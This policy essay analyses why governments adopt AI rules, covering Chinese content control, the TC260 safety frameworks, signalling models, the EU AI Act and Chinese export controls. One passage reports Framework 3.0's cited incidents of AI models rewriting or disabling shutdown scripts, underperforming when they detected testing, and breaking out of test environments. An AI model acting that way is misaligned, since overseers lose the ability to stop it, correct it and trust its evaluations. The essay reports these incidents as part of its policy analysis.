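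An official who writes that AI must be *anquan* therefore does not have to say whether the danger comes from an accident or an enemy. Party doctrine gives officials little reason to separate the two. State Security Minister Chen Yixin calls for a "holistic approach to national security" in an essay that appears in English in Cowhig (2026), *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*. This doctrine treats threats to the Party's rule, the economy and the public as parts of one problem. A regulator who follows it can address political rumours, voice-cloning fraud and AI agents that ignore instructions in one document and make the same companies responsible for all three. In the 2024 version of its framework, TC260 warned of AI-generated content "threatening the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security".

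The word "controllable" is just as ambiguous. For years, Chinese leaders promised to keep AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the Carnegie Endowment concluded from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology rather than the technical safety of the systems. "Loss of control" (*shikong*, 失控) also covers different kinds of failure. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses it both for AI that escapes human control and for a single robot that goes wrong in an automated warehouse. Observers therefore learn little from counting how often a Chinese document mentions loss of control unless they check what kind of failure each passage describes.

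### Binding rules on what chatbots say

The main binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes it as the world's first legally binding instrument specifically about generative AI. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of values, and must not generate content that incites subversion or harms the country's image. Article 17 also requires them to file their algorithms with the CAC before release if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise society. That description fits a popular chatbot much better than a dangerous system in a laboratory.

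The measures do not cover research and development, or systems that companies use but do not offer to the public. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is content control, because a model that only its developers can use will not spread forbidden ideas. Such a model could still break into other systems or help build a more dangerous successor, so a government that feared losing control of AI above all would have had good reason to regulate development.

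The exclusion also reflects a wish for growth, alongside the priorities of censors. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, covered more than public services, and regulators narrowed it after scholars and companies objected. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a government ready to give up some control to catch up, after ChatGPT had overtaken Chinese companies while the economy was weak. But the draft's strictest demands were also about content. Developers would have had to guarantee "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, and to fine-tune a model within three months of discovering unlawful content.

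Singer and Sheehan see the episode as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong, as they did from 2020 to 2022, and loosen it when they feel weak. That pattern is some evidence that fear of catastrophe was not the main motive for the binding rules. ChatGPT made powerful AI look closer, which should have led a government afraid of catastrophe to regulate more strictly, yet the CAC's final text was milder than its draft. The evidence is not conclusive, because falling behind also gave even a worried government more reason to avoid strict rules.

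A technical standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 shows companies what the CAC will accept. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language and media, it requires developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of core socialist values, such as "undermining national unity and social stability", top the list. Other items resemble those in international standards. Developers must also maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, in every language their service supports, and update it at least once a month. A commercial set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

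The filing requirement enforces the standard, because no company can legally launch a public model until the model has passed the CAC's tests. Singer and Sheehan report that CAC teams have audited companies, focusing strongly on how their models answer politically sensitive questions. The system has not kept many products off the market, since companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023.

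A newer testing project has a similar emphasis. In July 2026, a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a safety benchmark that will also cover 31 risks, as Richard Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not listed by name. "Value alignment" could include it, but in China the phrase could equally mean agreement with socialist values.

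The Cybersecurity Law ranks above these rules, and its latest revision took effect on 1 January 2026. *Safeguarding the Healthy Development of AI with Cybersecurity Law* (Zou Xuegeng, 2026) quotes the new Article 20, under which the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Article 20 gives the state these tasks without naming a particular danger. The revision also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for network operators whose neglect of their legal duties has especially serious consequences for cybersecurity. Those duties apply to ordinary hacking and data breaches as well as to AI.

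### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

Explicit warnings about runaway AI entered Chinese policy through TC260's safety frameworks, which the committee writes under the CAC's guidance and has updated every September since 2024. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the wording of the first two. In 2024, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI competing with humans for control by acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power. In 2025, it added that such behaviour might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and it made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

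TC260 published Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Its preface states that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The committee also calls for research into shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

The biggest change is that TC260 now describes reported incidents as well as possible risks. In a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour, it cites industry reports of models that kept running after a shutdown command and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Other models reportedly detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others, according to the reports, broke out of their test environments to raise their scores and entered real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI systems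 harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

The same document serves other aims, so an observer could quote it as evidence for almost any motive. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", warns about models that output illegal information, and lists foreign export controls among the threats to China's supply chain.

None of the frameworks is legally binding. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes Framework 3.0 as "guidance, not law". In an interview in Huaqiao's *AI Safety Governance Is Upgraded Again!* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng agrees but adds that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they inspect companies. Chinese developers therefore have some reason to follow it.

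The CAC may also have a bureaucratic reason for publishing these documents. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* points out that the regulator has not hurried to write new binding rules since its rules on generative AI, and suggests that the annual updates help it maintain its influence. If so, TC260 would need new material for each edition, and there is plenty of international research on loss of control to draw from. This could explain some of the growth in language about loss of control, but it hardly explains why the committee chose such detailed examples.

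### Agents, *Qiushi* and the planned AI law

In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. According to Reuters, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It is unclear how far they bind companies. Reuters uses the word "require" but mentions no penalty, and guidelines generally rank below a regulation such as the 2023 measures.

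The starkest warning appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, on 16 November 2026. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and even threaten human survival, during an "intelligence explosion" in which it rapidly becomes more capable. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026).

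The article has no legal force, and the warning is a single sentence that comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan uses all these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone, and that governments should work through the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped set up in Shanghai in 2026. The article also criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. It recommends that countries begin with uncontroversial projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and leave industry room to experiment. It does not propose slowing AI development.

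Two months earlier, Chen Yixin had described the dangers of AI quite differently. In an essay published in the CAC's journal on 13 September, he listed six risks, which JRJ's *AI Development Brings Six Major Risks and Challenges* (2026) summarises. First, he writes, hostile forces use AI to produce rumours and stir up conflict, "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The other five are cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technological monopolies, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare.

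None of Chen's six headings covers AI that escapes human control. He mentions AI agents in his section on espionage, where he warns that outsiders could take over an agent's access to a device and steal the user's information. TC260's box, published the next day, instead describes models breaking the rules themselves. The CAC was behind both publications, since it owns the journal and guided the framework.

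China still had no national AI law in early December 2026. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and to create safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI, according to Caixin's *China Will Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). Zou and Zhang recount that the government put an AI law on its legislative plan in June 2023, then delayed the law while concentrating on catching up with American companies. Wang gave no details showing whether the law will deal with loss of control.

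| Document | Date | Legal force | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Binding on services offered to the public | Socialist values, filing before release |
| Security standard for generative AI | In force November 2025 | Applied through the filing process | 31 risks, at least 2,000 test questions |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force January 2026 | Statute, but sets general tasks for the state | Risk monitoring and supervision |
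| Safety frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | None, though regulators may use them as a yardstick | Self-copying, power-seeking, refusal to shut down |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidelines; penalties unclear | Detecting and blocking improper behaviour |
| Chen Yixin's essay | September 2026 | None | Political security first of six risks |
| *Qiushi* article | November 2026 | None | Possible threat to human survival |
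| National AI law | Planned | None yet | Not known |

### What analysts make of the record

Colville believes that the shared vocabulary has led Western researchers to see more agreement than there is. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a strong similarity between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risks. Colville answers that regulators had been preparing the new security standard since at least February 2024, and that ten of the 17 signatories contributed to it. So the companies knew what the CAC meant by *anquan* when they signed.

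To show what the official definition produces, Colville tested three models from companies that had signed the pledge or worked on the standard. Colville asked each one in English whether it could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and stated that the Chinese government was working hard to protect the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also recommended government initiatives. When asked about the democratisation process in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that there was no such thing.

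A few answers from three models are a small sample, though they would surprise few specialists. They are good evidence that Chinese companies release models that censor politics, but no evidence about whether officials also fear runaway AI, because a government with both concerns would approve the same chatbots. The argument about the pledge is stronger because it concerns what the companies understood when they signed. But a company can mean two things by *anquan*. Colville also accepts that some of the listed risks match international ones and that scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risk with their Chinese counterparts.

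Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022, and they argue that the term has since gained a second meaning. Senior academics with close ties to the government began to write about loss of human control. The companies' pledge closely resembled the promises that AI developers from around the world had made in Seoul in May 2024. In early 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Xi Jinping warned the Politburo that AI could bring unprecedented risks. Later that year, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in Framework 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

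Events in 2026 have mostly supported Singer and Sheehan on this point. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 repeated his demand in Framework 3.0. Much of their disagreement with Colville comes from using different documents. Colville relies on the standard that companies must meet, while Singer and Sheehan give more weight to expert opinion, pledges and frameworks.

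Despite growing attention to frontier risk, the people who work on it are the weakest group in the contest between control and speed that SCSP describes. The 2023 measures fit that description, since censors kept the content rules and filing, industry won an exemption for research and internal use, and nobody obtained a duty to prevent loss of control. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The new safety association is a coalition of existing institutions with limited resources, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that this design spared the government from choosing among rival bodies.

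Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, objects to the assumption that China has a single motive. In a *Financial Times* column of November 2026, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *What the West Has Not Understood About AI Safety in China* (Sacks, 2026), she accepts that Party control is central and that the government reviews models before release mainly to check their content. But she finds other motives too. Regulators often act after an incident has upset the public, because the Party needs to appear responsive to keep power. Protests by Wuhan taxi drivers against Baidu's driverless cars caught the leadership's attention, and Chinese courts have ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI. The courts are also working out who must pay when AI causes harm, and new rules on companion chatbots aim to prevent self-harm.

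As evidence of Chinese concern about catastrophe, Sacks cites Framework 3.0 and a September 2026 report on frontier AI risks with links to the CAC. The report covers attacks on critical infrastructure and a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it recommends evaluations before deployment. Sacks is arguing against Americans who use China's supposed indifference as a reason to reject safety rules at home. Her evidence is strong enough for that purpose because it shows that people close to the regulator take the risk seriously enough to write about it. The column offers little evidence on whether the leadership would give up anything to reduce that risk.

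### What content control would explain by itself

Most of the binding rules would probably exist even if nobody in Beijing had worried about runaway AI. A government that wants to control political speech has reason to demand socialist values, inspect chatbots before release, write thousands of test questions and leave unreleased systems alone. For these rules q is close to 1, so they provide almost no evidence about risk concern.

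Content control explains much less about the warnings on AI that copies itself, refuses to shut down or threatens human survival, because these warnings do not help censors remove political content such as statements about Taiwan. TC260's warning about models that hide their abilities in tests is a partial exception. Censors also have reason to worry about this kind of deception, since a model that gave approved answers while the CAC was testing it and different ones afterwards would defeat censorship as well as safety testing.

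Motives other than content control could also confound the evidence. *Qiushi*'s warning helps China argue for global institutions in which it has a large role, TC260 published Framework 3.0 in English and Chinese at the same time, apparently to reach foreign readers too, and the CAC gains influence by publishing regularly. Because writing about catastrophe takes little effort, any of these motives could lead a government to do it without being worried.

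For illustration, suppose a concerned government would publish such warnings with probability 0.9 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and an observer who put the probability of concern at 0.30 should raise it to 0.44. Further frameworks, speeches and articles add little evidence, since they may share the same diplomatic motive.

Some features of the warnings are harder to explain as diplomacy. Framework 3.0, a technical document for Chinese developers, describes rewritten shutdown scripts. A government that only wanted to sound responsible would not need that detail and could simply repeat that AI must stay under human control, as Xi did. The detail suggests that the specialists who wrote the framework follow the research closely and expect developers to act on it, though it is weaker evidence about the leadership.

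Content control can thus explain most of the Chinese rules that impose serious burdens, while the passages it cannot explain impose almost none. The agent guidelines come closest to combining a burden on companies with a concern about AI's own behaviour. But an agent that deletes files or leaks passwords harms its users and their employers, so even a government unconcerned about danger to humanity would have reason to want better ways of stopping it.

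### Whether a controlling state has its own reason to fear AI

The wish to control speech might also make Chinese leaders more likely to worry about AI risk. The Communist Party tries to prevent any organisation from gaining power outside its supervision, and an AI system that no human could control would also escape the Party's control. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. On this view, a leadership that fears independent newspapers should fear a superintelligence outside its control even more.

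If that is right, observers should start with a higher estimate of Chinese concern but not raise it again for each new censorship rule. Of the hypothetical 1,000 governments, 300 are concerned about AI risk. Suppose that 180 of those 300 (60 percent) and 210 of the other 700 (30 percent) are preoccupied with political control. Learning that a government is among these 390 should raise an observer's estimate of the probability that it is concerned from 0.30 to 0.46. But observers already know that China is preoccupied with political control, so if all such governments censor chatbots, another Chinese censorship rule leaves the estimate at 0.46.

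There are also reasons to doubt that the desire for control leads to fear of AI itself. Most of the dangers Chen describes come from human opponents: hostile forces, foreign spies and rival states. An official who thinks mainly about enemies will tend to see AI as a weapon, and the usual response to an enemy's weapon is to build a better one. Experience with censorship could also make leaders overconfident. Singer and Sheehan write that China appears increasingly sure that it can control its language models' output. Training a model to avoid forbidden topics does not ensure that it will shut down on command, but leaders who have seen censorship succeed may expect shutdown to be manageable too.

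Powerful AI would also be useful to a controlling state. Cowhig notes that China's national "AI Plus" programme covers public safety, law enforcement and cyberspace governance. Leaders who expect such benefits may fear losing control of AI and still want the most capable system that obeys them. They would then sincerely want to keep AI under human control but have little interest in slowing its development, unless they came to believe that faster development made disobedience more likely.

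The filing system could still become important for safety, whatever the motive behind it. Singer and Sheehan describe how regulators learned from the 2022 registry for recommendation algorithms what information to demand from companies, then adapted it to generative AI. Regulators could adapt it again by adding tests for resistance to shutdown or by including unreleased models. Either step would require new technical work but no new bureaucracy. Including unreleased models would also be harder to explain as censorship, because the public does not yet see their output.

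## Industrial protection and digital sovereignty

A government that uses AI rules to control speech gains something at home in return for the burden of regulating. Rules that favour domestic firms can leave the government with even less of that burden, because foreign companies bear part of it.

Suppose a testing requirement costs AI developers 100 units a year, of which 80 fall on foreign companies. A government that cares only about domestic losses would count the remaining 20. If domestic firms gain customers worth 15 while foreign models wait for approval, the rule's net cost to the government (its cost minus any side benefits) is 5. If those customers are worth 25, the net cost is −5, and the government would want the rule even if it believed there was no catastrophic risk.

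Digital sovereignty has a similar effect, though its value is harder to measure. A government that wants key technology under its own control may welcome the power to inspect or refuse foreign models, whether or not any domestic firm profits.

### When a side benefit ruins a signal

In *Essays on the Economic Effects of Vanity and Career Concerns*, the economist Jerker Denrell (1998) worked out how large a side benefit has to be before it makes a costly signal useless. He starts from a separating equilibrium, in which sincere and insincere people act differently, so others can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they all act alike. In one of his examples, a wealthy person receives a marriage proposal and cannot tell what the suitor is after.

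In Denrell's model, a sender decides whether to approach a receiver, at a cost C, and the receiver decides whether to respond. A response is worth B₁ to a sincere sender and a smaller amount, B₂, to an insincere one. If C lies between B₂ and B₁, only sincere senders approach, and the receiver can trust them. Denrell then adds a benefit F that both kinds of sender get from approaching, even if the receiver turns them down. Once B₂ + F exceeds C, insincere senders also find it worthwhile to approach, and the separating equilibrium disappears.

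For AI rules, the sender is a government considering a rule, and the receiver is a rival that may hold back in response. The side benefit is the gain to home industry, which doesn't depend on the rival's response. The table uses the values from Denrell's figure, with B₁ = 6, B₂ = 2 and C = 4.

| Side benefit | Net cost of the rule | Outcome | Gain to a concerned government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Only a concerned government adopts it, and the rival holds back | 2 |
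| 2 | 2 | The same | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | Neither adopts it, because the rival would not trust it | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | Both adopt it, and the rival ignores it | 1 |
| 8 | −4 | The same | 4 |

A rule can fail to signal concern about risk even when its net cost is positive. With a side benefit of 3, the rule has a net cost of 1 to the government that makes it, but an unconcerned government would still adopt it to get a response worth 2. A rival would therefore be wrong to trust every rule with a positive net cost. For the rule to be a reliable signal, its net cost has to be at least as high as the value of the response to an unconcerned government.

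In an AI race, if an unconcerned government could use its rival's pause to gain a decisive lead, B₂ might exceed 4. The rule would then not separate concerned governments from unconcerned ones, even without a side benefit. This is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest identified.

The lower rows also depend on how suspicious the rival is. In Denrell's model, the receiver gains S by responding to a sincere sender and loses D by responding to an insincere one. When both kinds of sender act alike, the receiver responds only if the probability of sincerity is at least D / (S + D). If S and D are equal, that threshold is one half, well above the 0.3 used earlier for the share of concerned governments. A rival with much to gain from mutual restraint and little to lose from misplaced trust might restrain itself even at 0.3.

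A concerned government can thus be worse off when its safety rule helps home industry. If the side benefit rises from 2 to 3, the government loses the rival's restraint, and industry has to gain 8 before the government is as well off as before. Denrell gives the political example of Lyndon Johnson, who in the early 1940s declined an attractive oil deal so that nobody could associate him with oil interests if he later ran for president.

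A government that cannot give up the side benefit can make its rule stricter instead. If industry gains 3, a rule that costs 5 restores the separation. Denrell finds that sincere senders have to use costlier signals when there are other reasons to send them, and that both sides lose as those other reasons grow. In his example, everyone at a dinner compliments the food, so a guest can convey real appreciation only through excessive enthusiasm. Side benefits can gradually weaken a signal in Bénabou and Tirole's model, and the two credit Denrell with showing that such benefits can also destroy it completely.

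### Bootleggers and Baptists

Denrell treats the sender as one person with one set of preferences, but most regulation comes from a coalition. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a side benefit can get into a rule even if the officials who write the rule do not care about that benefit.

Yandle reviewed proposed federal regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew a good deal. He also found that companies did not always oppose expensive rules, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. A rule can protect a company from competitors, and Yandle traces this use of rules to the London weavers who got a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the kingdom to match London's dimensions.

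His name for the theory comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

The Baptists in Yandle's story are sincere, and they may be right about alcohol. Yandle thinks that coalitions of Baptists and bootleggers do best when there is a widespread public concern to address, so even if AI is proven dangerous, a particular AI rule may still have bootleggers behind it. But the rule doesn't depend on their support if the Baptists could have passed it alone.

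Yandle adds a third interest that observers of AI rules tend to forget, that of the regulators themselves. Regulators try to keep their own costs down, so they prefer simple, uniform rules that are easy to enforce and leave little room for mistakes. A rule may burden foreign companies because regulators intended it to, or because they chose a threshold that was easy to measure and most of the companies above it happened to be foreign.

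### Who pays for the EU AI Act

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states broad aims: a well-functioning internal market, "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. It does not mention catastrophe. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, lists risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves, and difficulty controlling whether a model follows human intentions.

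The strictest duties for such models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, which began to apply in August 2025 and cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

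Few European companies train models of that size. Most developers above the threshold are American, several are Chinese, and Mistral in France is the main European candidate. European companies therefore bear only a small share of the burden that this part of the Act places on developers, which would have to be true if the Act were meant as industrial protection.

The Trump administration objects to EU digital rules in general, and the AI Act has been a lesser grievance than Europe's digital taxes and its laws on online platforms. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign taxes, fines and regulations that burden American technology companies. That August he said that such rules were designed to harm American technology while sparing Chinese companies. The Commission answers that its rules treat all companies in the European market alike, and that the EU has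 a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. Both claims can be true, since a rule that doesn't mention nationality can still fall mostly on foreign companies. Trade tribunals have their own tests for whether such a rule is disguised protection.

The behaviour of European industry is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Act was meant to protect it. In November 2023, during negotiations on the Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other systems are built, partly out of concern for Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on much of the Act. Companies do not normally campaign against rules that protect them. These companies may have misjudged their interests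 or wanted protection in some other form, but there is little sign that they got the Act passed.

Digital sovereignty fits the record better than industrial protection does. The EU makes few of the most capable models and depends on models made elsewhere, so a law with worldwide reach gives it influence over them that it would otherwise lack. One of the law's recitals states the EU's ambition to be a global leader in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. A government could want that kind of influence without believing that a model might escape human control. Such a government would have less reason to list self-copying among the risks, though legislators can easily add an item to a recital.

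### What a delay reveals

In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The biggest change was a delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed applying them only once the technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. It also proposed lighter paperwork for medium-sized companies. Its reasons were that the standards were late and that Europe had to become more competitive.

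The Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules, which are expensive for banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers all over Europe. The proposal left in place the main duties for the largest models, those with systemic risk, which fall mainly on American and Chinese developers.

The proposal is weak evidence about why the EU wanted its rules for large models, because different motives could have led to the same choice. A protectionist would have made it, but so would a government that worried about catastrophe and saw recruitment software as a lesser problem, or an official with neither concern who could not enforce standards that did not yet exist.

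The postponement is better evidence about the high-risk rules themselves. A government that postpones a rule for the sake of competitiveness shows that it thinks the burden of the rule outweighs everything it hoped to gain. This limits how strong its motives can be in total, but doesn't show how much each one contributes. The limit also applies only to conditions at the time. Yandle lists several developments that weaken support for an existing regulation, including new technology, unexpected changes in costs and new information about who benefits. Even a rule that a government adopted out of real concern can lose majority support if its costs rise.

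Before the American tariff threats, the EU's obligations on large models cost Europe little. If keeping them means tariffs on European cars, the net cost is much higher, and a government that wanted the obligations only to help home firms would probably give them up. Keeping them under that pressure would be stronger evidence of a motive other than industrial protection. That motive could be sovereignty rather than fear of catastrophe, since officials who care about sovereignty may hold on to a rule more firmly once a foreign president demands its repeal.

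Sovereignty can also be a reason for looser rules. The day before the Commission published its proposal, France and Germany hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Leaders who want Europe to have its own AI companies have a reason to reduce those companies' costs, even if they want tight rules for everyone else's models.

### A Chinese rule written to reassure investors

China's 2023 measures on generative AI list development and security as equal priorities, but Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article drafted in 2024, that development took precedence. In her view, the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signaled to companies and investors that the government wanted the industry to grow.

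Her argument draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that laws influence people by conveying information and helping them coordinate, as well as by threatening punishment. Zhang argues that this matters more in China because agencies and courts have wide discretion over enforcement and look to the leadership for direction. They can learn as much from how a text changed during drafting as from its final wording. The first draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Most were dropped after companies lobbied, and investors took the change as a signal of the government's intentions.

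The AI measures changed in the same direction. Regulators narrowed their scope to services offered to the public and replaced the requirement that output be true and accurate with a duty to take appropriate steps, which Zhang compares to a negligence standard. Providers could now warn users who broke the rules instead of having to suspend them. The measures prohibit companies from infringing intellectual property rights in training data but do not define what counts as infringement.

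Investors needed reassurance at the time. Between 2020 and 2022 a regulatory crackdown had reduced the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and in June 2023 youth unemployment passed 20 percent. The state also invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and bought from them, so strict regulation would have hurt it in several ways.

Enforcement up to early 2024 supported Zhang's reading. Eleven companies received licences two weeks after the measures took effect, and more than forty models and related applications were licensed by January. Lawyers told Zhang that by then many companies only needed to register with a local office. No Chinese AI company had yet been held responsible under these rules for harm its AI had caused to other people's rights.

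If she is right, foreign observers have misread measures that were meant to reassure Chinese investors. Officials who publish a mild rule to end uncertainty about a harsh one are helping their industry, and the industry can benefit on net even if the rule does no harm to foreign companies. The measures look like a burden to observers who compare them with having no rule, but Chinese investors compared them with the stricter April draft and were relieved.

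Growth is only part of Zhang's explanation. She calls fear of losing control over public debate the major driver of China's early AI regulation, which agrees with the evidence on content control. She also warns that leniency could let the technology outpace regulators and lead to accidents or even disasters. She expected little tightening as long as AI's harms did not immediately threaten social and political stability, which implies that a serious accident could change the government's mind quickly.

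Her comparison with Europe has proved less accurate. She expected EU officials to enforce the AI Act strictly, with fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and thought China's leniency might give its companies a short-term advantage. Within two years of her draft, the Commission was also proposing delays for the sake of competitiveness.

### Limits on taking Chinese models abroad

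In the summer of 2026 Chinese officials considered a measure that would have been costly for leading Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, whether closed or downloadable, including models not yet released. Officials also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and about restricting who could fund start-ups. They had not decided whether to limit access or how broad any limits would be.

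Three motives could explain such limits. One is safety, or keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. Two of the sources said officials were deeply worried about Anthropic's Mythos, a cybersecurity model that could find and exploit software flaws, and feared that Washington might use it against China. Officials who had seen what Mythos could do had reason to think about who might get hold of a Chinese equivalent. Another motive is secrecy, since foreign governments and companies can study models they can download. The third is commercial advantage. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes a tension between keeping the most valuable technology under control and making the rest of the world depend on Chinese technology. China's computing equipment exports in June 2026 were worth 53 percent more than a year earlier, and foreign customers for Chinese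 models may also buy Chinese chips and cloud services.

None of these motives involves fear that a model might escape human control. A model that could do that would be as dangerous in China as in the United States, and limits on foreign access would not stop it from running in China.

On 16 October the government published a draft revision of its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft would add 40 technologies, 14 of them banned and 26 restricted. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Public consultation was to run until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

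The government presents the AI items primarily as a safety measure. In a published interview, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that they would prevent misuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The spokesperson gave the example of technology that lets AI write and alter malicious code by itself, which terrorists or other hostile groups could use to attack critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

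The same interview shows how broadly officials can use the language of control. The spokesperson justified the whole revision, including the items on solar panels and gene therapy, as protection against technology "getting out of control" (*shikong*) and spreading improperly. Producing solar-grade silicon raises no concern about losing human oversight, but China leads the world in making solar panels and has an obvious interest in keeping the know-how at home.

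The exemptions are more informative than the stated reasons. The commerce ministry said a company could let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without an export licence. Installing the model on computers abroad would require a licence, but the ministry would grant it automatically in lower-risk cases, such as installation on a company's own overseas cloud. In its statement on the AI items, the ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source releases and extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The table compares the main features of the July talks and the October draft with the three motives.

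| Feature | Preventing misuse | Secrecy | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: possible limits on all foreign access to top models | Fits | Fits | Poor fit, since companies would lose customers |
| July: possible limits on who may fund start-ups | Poor fit | Fits | Fits in part, by keeping ownership at home |
| October: ban on exporting technology for AI-written malware | Fits | Fits in part | Poor fit |
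| October: foreigners may use restricted models online | Poor fit, since attackers can use them too | Fits, since the model stays in Chinese hands | Fits |
| October: automatic licences for open-source releases | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits, by spreading Chinese technology |
| October: solar and gene-therapy technology in the same revision | Poor fit | Fits | Fits |

No single motive explains every row. The malware ban looks like a sincere attempt to prevent misuse, but officials seem to have added the exemptions to avoid losing foreign customers. The ministry says it consulted major companies and considered the industry's needs, which would explain why talks about limiting access led to a draft that mostly permits it.

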